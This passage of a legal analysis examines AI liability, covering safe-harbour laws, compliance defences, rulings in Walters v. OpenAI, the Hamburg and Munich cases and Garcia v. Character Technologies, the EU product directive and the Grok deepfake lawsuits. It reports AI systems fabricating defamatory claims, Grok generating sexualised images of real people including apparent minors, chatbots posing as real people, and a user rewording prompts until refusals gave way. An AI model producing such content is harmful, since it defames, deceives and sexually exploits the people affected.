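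The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, presents the law as a voluntary, flexible framework. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance (2026), which lists OpenAI among its members, opposed it. The Alliance argued that companies would feel pressured to buy audits purely to defend themselves in court, and that the bill didn't explain how a standard becomes an "identified" one. It wanted the law to say that the lack of an audit can't by itself establish negligence. The enacted text says only that the law doesn't create liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard".

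SB 813 could still affect marking. The audits it covers assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law, including the AI Transparency Act, so the operator could commission an audit of its watermarking and offer the results as evidence. But the state has until 2028 to set up the system, and an audit showing that the watermark works would do little to help a court decide whether the operator should have let anyone imitate the doctor.

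### Fingerprints in the NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would give every American a federal intellectual property right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. Its lead sponsors are Senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, and it then went to the full Senate. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

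The bill would make people and companies liable for producing or distributing an unauthorised replica, according to Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight. The right would be intellectual property, so the doctor could argue that her claim falls within Section 230's exception for such rights.

The NO FAKES Act, a US Senate bill, would cap the damages owed by platforms that meet certain conditions. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade group for the adult industry, lists the conditions in its summary, *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*. A platform must register an agent, have a policy for terminating repeat infringers, remove replicas promptly after a valid notice, and use digital fingerprinting to block new uploads of material it has already removed. If it does all this and a court still finds it liable, it would pay at most $25,000 per work. Other platforms could pay up to $750,000.

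U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a digital fingerprint as an identifier, created by a hash function or another technique, that is "unique to a specific piece of material". Once the doctor has reported the clip, the network can store its fingerprint and block later uploads that match. Unlike a watermark, a fingerprint doesn't require the operator to have marked the clip. A match doesn't show who made it. The definition requires near certainty that different material won't match, so a strict system could miss a copy that the seller has cropped or generated again.

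The bill would protect the operator less than it would protect the network. The Free Speech Coalition says that tools designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas of real people can't use the platform safe harbour. A general video generator isn't such a tool, but its operator could still be liable on other grounds. If a court decided that the operator had "produced" the doctor's replica, the platform's duties to remove and fingerprint uploads would do little to protect the operator.

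Blackburn argues that AI shouldn't give scammers "a free pass" to exploit people's voices and faces. NetChoice, a technology trade group, and the American Civil Liberties Union oppose the bill. NetChoice's Amy Bos says in Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* that the bill gives platforms a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful content. The gap between $25,000 and $750,000 supports her point. But the 2026 version lets users contest a removal, through a procedure that Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* describes as modelled on the DMCA. Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call that some senators still wanted changes to avoid chilling speech.

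### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would offer AI developers the most direct trade of disclosure for immunity, but it is still a bill. It covers AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use when serving clients. The developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model's testing and limits, and a specification of how the model should behave. In return, clients couldn't sue the developer over the tool's errors unless the developer had been reckless or committed fraud or wilful misconduct.

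If a doctor relied on such a tool and misdiagnosed a patient, the patient could sue the doctor but generally not the developer. Lummis defends this by arguing that professionals already have a duty to exercise judgement, and can do so properly only if developers explain what their tools can't do. But the patient never agreed to this arrangement and may gain nothing from a published specification. A developer with something to hide could also keep its documents private and accept ordinary liability.

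The bill wouldn't help the operator in the fake endorsement. The seller isn't a professional serving a client, and the doctor is the victim, not the user. The required disclosures also describe the model in general and wouldn't show where any particular clip came from.

Some states have enacted narrower protections. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, bans certain intentional misuses of AI, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company isn't liable under that law merely because someone else used its system in a prohibited way. It also has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially following a recognised risk framework, such as the one NIST publishes for generative AI. Neither protection requires a watermark or stops a private person from suing under other laws.

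Utah gives businesses limited protection for disclosing AI. Under a 2025 law, the state cannot enforce its AI disclosure rules against a business whose AI system clearly identifies itself as AI at the start of a conversation and throughout it. The safe harbour covers only those rules. Utah also bars companies from defending themselves against an alleged consumer protection violation by saying that the AI made the statement.

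A federal law could override state claims without requiring companies to mark AI output. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pre-empt many state AI laws and stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. In the fake doctor example, such a law would favour the developer over the seller whether or not the clip carried a watermark. The recommendation alone doesn't change anyone's liability.

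### The safe harbours compared

| Rule and status | Measure required | Who gets protection | From which claims | How they lose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMCA Section 512 (law) | Accommodating standard technical measures, plus takedown and repeat-infringer policies | Hosts | Copyright damages over users' uploads | Interfering with a qualifying measure, ignoring valid notices, or knowing of infringement and not acting |
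| India's Section 79 and 2026 rules (law) | Labels and metadata; large networks must also verify uploaders' declarations | Intermediaries; unclear for generators | Claims over third-party information | Failing to label or verify, or knowingly permitting unlawful synthetic content |
| California AI Transparency Act (law) | Latent disclosure and a tool to read it | No one | None; compliance only avoids the Act's own penalties | Not applicable |
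| California SB 813 (law) | Voluntary audit under an identified standard | No one; defendants may use the audit as evidence | None; the audit is relevant in suits over harm from AI | Not applicable |
| NO FAKES Act (pending) | Fingerprinting, takedown and repeat-infringer policies | Platforms | Damages above $25,000 per work for unauthorised replicas | Failing to meet the conditions |
| RISE Act (pending) | Published model card and specification | Developers of tools that professionals use | Clients' claims over the tool's errors | Failing to disclose or update, recklessness, fraud or wilful misconduct |
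| Texas AI law (law) | Internal review under a recognised risk framework | Developers and deployers | The attorney general's claims under that law | Not following a framework, or not finding the violation through review |
| Utah disclosure law (law) | Clear notice throughout a conversation that the system is AI | Businesses using generative AI | Enforcement of the state's AI disclosure rules | Omitting the notice or making it unclear |

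## Do labels, warnings or regulatory compliance defeat a claim for damages?

A company without a safe harbour can still argue in court that it shouldn't have to pay because it followed the rules, which lawyers call the compliance defence. The operator of the video generator would argue that it put a lawful watermark on the fake doctor clip and warned its users against misuse. American courts normally treat such facts as evidence of care, which a jury can find insufficient. In cases against AI companies, German courts have given little weight to the fact that readers knew a machine wrote the text. Under a new EU directive on defective products, obeying the law excuses a company only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

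### Obeying a rule and breaking one

Under section 288C of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a company can obey a statute and still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics, sets out general rules on civil wrongs in the Restatements of Torts. These aren't binding, but American judges often consult them, and many state courts have adopted parts of them. Section 16 of the Restatement (Third)'s volume on physical and emotional harm keeps the rule on statutes and treats compliance as evidence in the defendant's favour. Legislators usually set a minimum with typical cases in mind and may never have considered the danger that hurt a particular plaintiff.

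Breaking a rule has a stronger effect. Under section 14 of the same volume, a defendant that violates a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was designed to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect the class of people that includes the victim. The jury then doesn't have to decide whether the defendant behaved reasonably. In California, a violation creates only a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut. In either case, the victim must prove that the violation caused the harm.

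The Restatement's volume on product liability takes the same approach. Under section 4, a product that breaks a safety rule is defective with respect to the risk the rule addresses, but obeying the rule is only one factor the court considers. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost her hand and forearm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The federal drug regulator had approved the drug's label, but the US Supreme Court let stand a Vermont jury's verdict that the warning was inadequate.

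Some states give compliance more weight. Texas, for example, presumes that a manufacturer isn't liable for a product's design or labelling if the product met a mandatory federal safety standard for the risk in question. Obeying California's marking law wouldn't create that presumption, because the law isn't federal.

Marking rules help people find out whether AI made a clip, but the doctor's complaint is about impersonation. A perfect watermark is therefore decent evidence that the operator took care to disclose the use of AI, but weak evidence that it took care over whose face its customers could use. The doctor faces the same problem if the watermark is missing, because the operator can reply that the marking law wasn't written to stop impersonation.

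### Why a warning doesn't excuse a poor design

The operator could also point to its warnings. American product liability law treats inadequate warnings and defective designs as separate faults, so a good warning doesn't automatically defeat a claim about the design. Under section 2 of the product liability volume, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. According to the commentary, a manufacturer should generally adopt a safer design, if it reasonably can, instead of relying on a warning that leaves much of the danger in place.

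The commentary gives the example of a worker who slips while jumping onto a moving garbage truck and loses his foot in the compactor. The truck carried a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away. He can still argue that the truck needed a guard, because a warning doesn't help someone who is falling. The older Restatement was more favorable to manufacturers. Under it, a seller could assume that people would read and follow a warning, and a product that was safe when they did wasn't defective.

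The doctor is in an even worse position than the worker, who could at least read the sign. The warnings in the operator's terms of use are for the supplement seller, who intends to ignore them, and the label on the clip is for viewers, so neither helps the doctor protect herself. Her lawyers would argue that the operator should have changed the design, perhaps by requiring proof of consent before animating a real person's face or by refusing to generate medical endorsements by named people.

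The operator could reasonably reply that a consent check would burden satirists and film-makers, and that a determined seller could forge the consent. The doctor also faces a more basic obstacle, because American product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage, and she has lost reputation and control over her likeness. She would probably have to make the design argument in a negligence claim, where a court might find it persuasive but wouldn't have to follow the product liability rules.

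### Walters v. OpenAI

Warnings can help a company more in a defamation case, because the claim depends on how readers understand the words. In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely reported that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Riehl, who sat on the group's board, found the answer suspicious and established within about 90 minutes that it was false. He never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI.

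A Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. *Defamation in the AI Age*, an account of the case by the law firm Haynes Boone, says she had three independent grounds.

1. **Meaning.** ChatGPT had warned Riehl repeatedly that it could be wrong, and he knew from experience that it made things up. The version he used also had a knowledge cutoff earlier than the lawsuit. A reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, and Riehl himself didn't believe it.
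2. **Fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that releasing a system known to make mistakes was negligent in itself, but Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. OpenAI's expert described its efforts to reduce and warn of errors as industry-leading, and Walters didn't contest that evidence.
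3. **Damages.** Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual loss. He couldn't get punitive damages either, since he had never asked for a retraction.

The disclaimers therefore helped OpenAI in two ways, as a reason for readers to doubt the answer and as evidence that OpenAI took care. But Walters would have lost even without them, because he had suffered no loss and had no evidence of fault. Cason had refused to dismiss the case at the outset, so OpenAI had to go through the exchange of evidence before the disclaimers helped it.

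Eric Goldman points out in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if disclaimers like these are always enough, lawsuits of this kind have no future. The ruling doesn't establish that they are always enough, because it concerns one unusually well-informed reader, and a Georgia trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts. Goldman also has doubts about comparing OpenAI with industry practice, since a company that size largely sets the practice and will usually meet it, while a smaller rival might not. Watermarking could favor the largest companies in the same way if their marking methods become the benchmark for reasonable care.

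### The Hamburg order against xAI

Four months later a German court reached the opposite result. xAI's chatbot Grok has its own account on the social network X. In August 2025 it replied to a user with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a political campaign group, with the claim that a high share of its money came from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any government money, directly or indirectly.

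On 23 September the Hamburg Regional Court (2025) ordered xAI to stop spreading Grok's claim or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Because the claim was damaging in its context, xAI had to show that it was true, and it offered no evidence. The court saw no reason to think users would discount a statement just because an AI had written it. Grok's statement that its answers were based on facts gave users more reason to trust them. The court also held that xAI had adopted the statements as its own by presenting them on its account.

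Google made a more developed version of the argument in the Munich case over its AI Overviews. The summaries appeared under a heading labelling them as AI, and Google argued that sensible users know they must check such text against the linked pages. In its judgment of 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court (2026) accepted that this might be true but held Google liable anyway, because a speaker isn't normally excused just because further research would show a statement to be false. German courts already take this view of newspaper headlines, which many people read without opening the paper. The judges added that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to treat them as unreliable.

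The Munich judges also noted that the summaries themselves contained no hint that they might be wrong. A company that prints a clear warning next to each answer could therefore still argue in Germany that its case is different. But the heading in the Munich case was effectively a visible AI label, and Google still lost. The court also briefly addressed the EU's AI Act, saying that it gives people an additional way to complain to a regulator and does not affect their existing remedies.

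### What readers believe and what victims lose

The Georgia and German cases differ partly because the plaintiffs sought different remedies. Walters wanted damages and had to prove fault, while Campact and the publishers in the Munich case wanted the false statements to stop, which German courts can order without fault. The audiences also differed. Riehl was a single reader who knew the subject and had seen the warnings, whereas Grok posted its answer publicly, to people who mostly had no special reason to doubt it.

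All three courts still asked how people would understand the words, and a notice can change how people understand them. If the supplement seller had written "AI-generated, this doctor has not endorsed our product" across the whole screen, hardly anyone would think the doctor had praised the pill, and her defamation claim would be much weaker.

But her complaint about the use of her face would hardly change. Many American states let people sue over the commercial use of their name or likeness without consent, and German law protects a person's image in a similar way. Those claims depend on whether she agreed, so a notice that she didn't agree does not help the person who used her face. A notice would also do little for the people shown undressed in fake images that Grok users made.

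A label may help the defendant against some of her possible claims without settling them. A well-known person can also sue for false endorsement under federal trademark law, and that claim depends on whether the advertisement is likely to confuse people. A prominent label would help the defendant, but a tiny "AI" in the corner might not.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important American ruling on whether AI software is a product came two days after *Walters*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after growing attached to a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. She sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida. Character.AI argued that strict product liability didn't apply because the chatbot was software rather than a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New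 Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in it, such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not where they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app". She also allowed claims for negligence, failure to warn and deceptive practices. The deceptive practices claim rested partly on chatbot messages claiming to come from real people and on characters with labels such as "Therapist". A company would struggle to rely on a notice that its characters are artificial when their messages contradict it.

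Conway also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the chatbot's model and had taken a substantial part in integrating it, and Conway found these allegations enough to treat Google as the possible maker of a defective component. This matters to developers that supply models to other businesses.

Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* criticizes most of the ruling. Goldman thinks there is no real line between the app and its content, because nobody can explain what is wrong with a chatbot's design without discussing what the chatbot says. He also worries that model developers would stop licensing their models if they risked strict liability for every service built on them. His first objection seems too strong for a feature like an age check, which a court can assess without reading any chats. It is more persuasive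 when the alleged defect is that a model produces a certain kind of content.

The doctor in the fake clip could complain that the operator's service accepts footage of anyone without asking about consent, which is a complaint about a feature of the product. But a complaint that the model made her say something false is about expression, and under Conway's reasoning she has no product claim for that.

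No jury decided *Garcia*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the suit in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or ask to reopen the case. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed in principle to settle several related suits. Conway's ruling took Garcia's allegations as true, and no appeals court reviewed it.

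### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union has answered in legislation the question that Conway had to work out from older cases. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, software is a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, so no court has interpreted it in a dispute over such a product. Generators launched before then stay under the old rules, though a court may have to decide when a major new version counts as a new product.

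Liability under the directive is strict, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including labelling, instructions and foreseeable use, so a warning is relevant, but the directive does not make it decisive.

Under this directive, a firm that puts its name on a product counts as the manufacturer, even if someone else built it. The maker of a component can also be liable if the component made the product defective. A developer that only supplies a model has no marking duty under Article 50 of the AI Act, but it could be liable under the directive if its model was the defective part. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity.

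Most victims would find it hard to prove a defect inside an AI system, and the directive helps them in two ways. If the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets and keep requests proportionate. In certain situations, the court must also presume that the product was defective, including when the defendant fails to disclose that evidence or when the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

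Compliance remains a defence only if the manufacturer proves that the defect "is due to compliance of the product with legal requirements", meaning that the law forced the defect on it. Suppose that a compulsory watermark distorted an X-ray image and a patient received the wrong treatment. The manufacturer might have a defence if it could not have complied in any other way. The operator in the doctor's case couldn't use this defence, because no marking rule prevents it from checking for consent.

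Blaming the seller wouldn't help the operator much either. Under Article 13, a company's liability to the victim stays the same even if a third party's act also contributed to the damage. If national law allows, the operator can try to recover money from the seller afterwards, but it takes the risk that the seller has disappeared or is bankrupt. A manufacturer also can't limit its liability to the victim by contract. For the claims it covers, the directive largely removes the benefit a company might expect from a watermark or log that points to someone else.

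It defines products broadly, but only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data. It excludes property that the victim used exclusively for professional purposes, and data used for professional purposes. The preamble gives financial loss on its own and breaches of privacy as examples of harm that can't be the basis of a claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling a software agent under its brand is therefore liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for the money the agent loses. People with excluded losses can still sue under other national or EU rules.

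The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped some of these people by making fault-based claims under national law easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who supports a new attempt. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that legislators disagree about a new attempt. A Green member mocked the idea that liability rules hold back innovation, saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

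### Could a missing watermark prove a defect?

If a generator fails to mark its output as Article 50 of the AI Act requires, a victim could argue that a court must presume the generator defective. No court has considered this argument, and it faces several obstacles.

Article 50 must first count as a "mandatory product safety requirement". The marking duty is mandatory, and it is part of a law that regulates AI systems much as the EU regulates machines and toys. But the EU describes it as a transparency duty, so a defendant would argue that it isn't a safety requirement.

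The rule must also be intended to protect against the risk of the damage the victim suffered, and the directive must cover that type of damage. Marking rules aim mainly to prevent deception, but the directive doesn't cover money people lose because a fake deceived them. If the person depicted in a fake develops depression, the directive covers that damage, but the marking rule wasn't aimed at preventing it.

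The argument works best for someone who was both deceived and physically hurt. A buyer might believe the fake doctor, stop taking prescribed medicine and end up in hospital. She could say that detectable marks exist to stop people from trusting fakes, and that injuries like hers happen when people trust one. But that presumption covers only the defect, and she would still have to link the defect to her injury. The court would presume the link if the damage is typical of that defect, or if she shows that the link is likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving it, for example because the technology is so complex. Either way, the operator could try to rebut the presumption by pointing out that she never checked for a watermark and wouldn't have seen one if she had. Her best answer would be that the social network normally detects such marks and labels the content. If the network doesn't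 do that, the missing mark probably made no difference.

She would also have to complain about the generator, not the clip. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case against the Austrian newspaper publisher Krone, that printing bad health advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product. A reader had followed a column's advice to leave grated horseradish on her foot for hours, when the author had meant minutes. The new directive's preamble excludes information, including the content of media files, from the definition of a product. This looks much like Conway's line between an app and the expressions within it.

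The AI Act's recent ban on systems that make intimate deepfakes would be a better basis for the presumption. It requires safeguards against generating the material and protects the person depicted. If a provider had no adequate safeguards and the victim suffered a medically recognised psychological injury, the damage would closely fit the harm the rule is meant to prevent. This is also untested, but a missing safeguard seems to be a greater risk to a provider than a missing watermark.

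### "The AI did it"

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (California Legislature, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). Assembly Bill 316 introduced this rule, which has been in force since January 2026. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office presented the law as a way to ensure accountability when AI causes harm (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

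If, in the example, the model invented the claim that nine in ten patients improved, neither company can avoid liability by blaming the model, because the operator developed or used the system and the seller used it. The seller can't defend itself by saying that it never asked for the figure, and the operator can't do so by saying that the figure had no source.

However, AB 316 doesn't create a claim or make anyone strictly liable. Defendants can still present evidence on causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and how much other people were at fault. Peter Henderson, in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), suggested that a model's creator could argue that a user's elaborate prompting or retraining had broken the causal link between the model and the harm. AB 316 leaves room for that argument because it attributes the harm to a person's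 actions. The argument would be stronger for an operator whose customer had spent days defeating the safeguards than for one whose customer, like the supplement seller, had only uploaded footage and made a request.

In California, evidence of the seller's fault could substantially reduce the damages the operator pays. In comparative-fault cases covered by the state's rule, each defendant pays only its own share of the damages for non-economic harm, including humiliation and injury to reputation. This rule is nearly the opposite of Article 13 of the EU directive.

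### The doctor's claim

The operator's watermark does little to weaken the doctor's claims. Her strongest claim under American law is over the commercial use of her face, and it depends on whether she consented. Whether the operator, as well as the seller, "used" her likeness is a harder question, and the watermark doesn't settle it. If she also claims negligence, the operator can present its watermark and terms of use as evidence of care, and she can reply that neither had anything to do with protecting her.

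In Europe, the new directive would help her only if the clip caused a medically recognised psychological injury. Distress and a damaged reputation aren't enough. She would do better under national image and personality laws or data protection law, which the directive leaves intact. The Hamburg and Munich rulings support her argument that a company is responsible for what its AI produces. But in both cases the company's own system published the statement, whereas here the seller posted the clip, so a court could place more of the responsibility on him. Those rulings also granted only injunctions. An order to stop generating fakes of her would be useful, but she would have to establish a separate right to compensation.

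### The buyers' claim

Labels matter more to the buyers, because they have to show that the clip misled them. A clear notice that the doctor hadn't endorsed the pill would defeat most of their claims, since they could hardly say they had relied on her endorsement. If the label said only "AI", they could still argue that they were misled. A disclaimer inside the generator wouldn't count against them as ChatGPT's warnings did against Walters, because Riehl was reading those warnings himself, while the buyers saw the clip on a social network and only the seller saw the disclaimer.

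The buyers' larger problem is that most of them lost only the price of the supplement, a type of loss that the EU directive excludes and American product liability generally doesn't cover. They would have to rely on fraud, consumer protection or negligence, and the seller is the natural defendant for fraud and consumer protection claims. Against the operator, they would need to show that it knew of the scheme or carelessly helped it, as the investors alleged against Meta in *Bouck*.

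In the EU, a buyer whom the pill made ill has a much simpler claim than one against the generator's operator. She can claim against the pill's manufacturer for a defective product, without proving fault or mentioning the video. She would probably pursue the operator only if the manufacturer, and anyone else in the EU liable for the pill, couldn't pay.

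## Can usage records move the blame from the developer to the user?

The buyers would need the video generator's usage logs to prove that its operator knew about the supplement seller's scheme. The operator would want the court to see them too, because they show that the seller asked for the clip. But the logs also record how the operator's system responded, so an operator that uses its logs to blame a user may have to explain why it didn't stop that user.

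Elon Musk's company xAI has argued in court that usage records can move the blame to the user. In July 2026 it used its records to sue a user of its chatbot Grok, while women, teenagers and an American city were suing xAI over what Grok had produced.

### What a log can prove

Suppose the operator's log for the seller's account contains the user's email address, payment card and IP addresses, and every request with its time, uploaded footage and result.

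The sign-up details identify an account, but the doctor still has to connect it to a person. In the United States, she could sue an unnamed defendant and seek a subpoena for the operator's records. Because the US Constitution protects anonymous speech, many courts would first want some evidence that her claim is sound. An IP address could then lead her to an internet provider, which could name its customer. But that customer might be a café or a service that hides people's locations. In England, a court can order a company that was involved in someone else's wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer, even if the company itself did nothing wrong.

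The requests show who contributed what, such as whether the seller or the model made up the claim that nine in ten patients improved.

Records of refusals are harder for the operator to use to shift blame. Suppose its system blocked nine of the seller's requests to imitate a real person, then allowed a reworded tenth. The nine refusals make it hard for the seller to say he didn't know the rules. They also show that the operator's software could detect such requests, and that the operator left the account open after nine attempts.

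Judge Seeborg's disputed reasoning in *Bouck v. Meta* suggests that an operator might know about those refusals even if no employee ever saw them. He thought a request to Meta's AI tool might have been enough to give Meta knowledge of a fraud. Actual knowledge matters less in a negligence claim, where the court can ask what a careful operator would have noticed. A court could therefore find an operator careless if it collected the records and never looked at them.

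This gives companies a reason to keep fewer records, but deleting them can also create legal risk. If a company destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side in a lawsuit it should have expected, a US federal judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company.

### How many images Grok made

xAI switched on a one-click image-editing feature on 29 December 2025, according to Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot*. Users of X, which belongs to the same group of companies, began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok's account posted many of the results publicly.

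The main estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated in the 11 days to 8 January. From that sample, it estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to depict children.

Those totals imply that roughly 13,000 images in the sample were sexualised and about 100 appeared to show children. Sampling error is therefore tiny for the larger figure but could move the smaller one by about a fifth either way. Judging whether an image is sexualised, or whether someone looks under 18, adds uncertainty. The sexualised category also covers more than nudity. Nolan (2026), in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex*, mentions an image of young girls in tiny bikinis.

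A count of images also can't show who requested them or how often the system refused. xAI's own records are the obvious source for that information.

xAI limited the feature on X to paying users on 8 or 9 January and added technical restrictions on 14 January. Paying users are usually easier to trace, since a card payment tends to lead to a name. But the women suing xAI in California see the change as an attempt to make money from the abuse, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*.

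### The claims against xAI

Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who has a child with Musk, sued in New York on 15 January, alleging that Grok produced sexual images of her, some from childhood photographs. xAI countersued because X's terms of service require users to bring disputes in Texas. St. Clair told Nolan that the terms don't apply because her claim concerns images made of her without her consent, not her own use of the platform.

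Much of her case has been taken up by a dispute over where it should be heard. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports that in July a New York judge refused to delay the case's transfer to Texas while she asked an appeals court to intervene. Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports that in August xAI asked a Texas court to let its own suit against her continue.

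The California class action began on 23 January. A South Carolina woman had posted a clothed photograph of herself on X and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. In her complaint, she brings eleven claims, including product liability, negligence and defamation, and notes that the image carried no AI label. A label might have eased her fear that people would think she had taken the picture herself, but the image would still have been public.

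The case now has four plaintiffs, one of whom isn't alleged to use X. She learned in February that police had arrested her father, and she alleges that he used Grok to alter images of her as a child. xAI asked the judge to move the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings, which would have let the prosecution of a user delay the claims against the company. The judge refused both requests on 28 September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. His ruling lets the case continue in California but doesn't decide whether xAI is liable.

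xAI also used records against the people suing it. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports its argument that the three plaintiffs who use X had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice about updated terms, and so had accepted the Texas clause. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen. A log of clicks can show that someone pressed a button, but not what the screen showed at the time.

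In August, Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused to send a Grok user's separate privacy suit to Texas because of that difference. The user "lacked reasonably conspicuous notice" of the clause, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint*.

A second California class action, first brought by teenagers from Tennessee, makes the most serious allegations about xAI's records. On 7 July, Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the plaintiffs, announced an amended complaint that added two plaintiffs. Adults had allegedly used Grok to turn their family photographs into child sexual abuse material. US law requires companies to report such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know of it. The plaintiffs allege that xAI's report about one of them contained only the original, innocent photograph and left out the generated images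 and the user's IP address. They say xAI then ignored investigators' requests and delayed the investigation for weeks.

If that is true, xAI had records that could identify the user but didn't give them to the police when they were needed. That would make it hard for the company to shift the blame to the user.

Baltimore has sued xAI under consumer protection law. The Labour MP Jess Asato brought a High Court claim in London in June for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. In July she asked for an order to stop Grok generating non-consensual sexualised images of her, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). AP's *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026) reports that Asato wants to establish that companies can be liable for how they design AI systems.

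Under English law, it is already a crime for users to request, create or share such images, as Moosavian (2026) explains in *How misuse of private information can protect the targets*. If Asato is right about the design, xAI can still owe her damages even when the user is guilty of a crime.

### xAI's suit against a user

On 14 July xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI accuses him of breaching its terms of service by using Grok to make sexual images of real adults and children from ordinary photographs. It was one of the first suits by an AI company against a user over AI-generated sexual material. Harwood hadn't publicly responded to the suit by mid-July.

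xAI's account of the facts depends heavily on what its system recorded. According to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026), it alleges that Harwood uploaded photographs to two accounts between 8 December 2025 and 18 February 2026. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* quotes further allegations that he opened the accounts under false identities and wrote misleading prompts. When the system refused, xAI says, he kept changing the wording and trying again. xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", as quoted in Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*.

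This argument adds evidence of the user's behavior to the tool argument that AI companies make about Section 230. The refusals help xAI because they suggest that the user knew the rules and set out to get around them. California's AB 316 leaves open the argument that a user's deliberate efforts can break the causal link between a model and the harm, and the refusals fit that argument.

The dates are less helpful to xAI. The uploads went on for just over ten weeks, the last five of them after the January restrictions. A victim's lawyer would ask when the first refusal happened, how many refusals came before the first image that got through, and why the accounts remained open. The lawyer could answer all three questions from the full log, which xAI has made relevant by suing.

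xAI wants damages, an order permanently barring Harwood from Grok, and reimbursement if his victims sue the company. The reimbursement claim rests on an indemnity clause in xAI's terms, under which users agree to cover its losses from their use of the service. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* points out that there was no sign of any suit against xAI by his victims.

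The clause doesn't reduce what xAI would owe a victim. Harwood could also dispute that he agreed to it. The August ruling on Grok's sign-up screens would give him an argument, though it concerned another user and doesn't bind the Texas court.

### What xAI's enforcement figures prove

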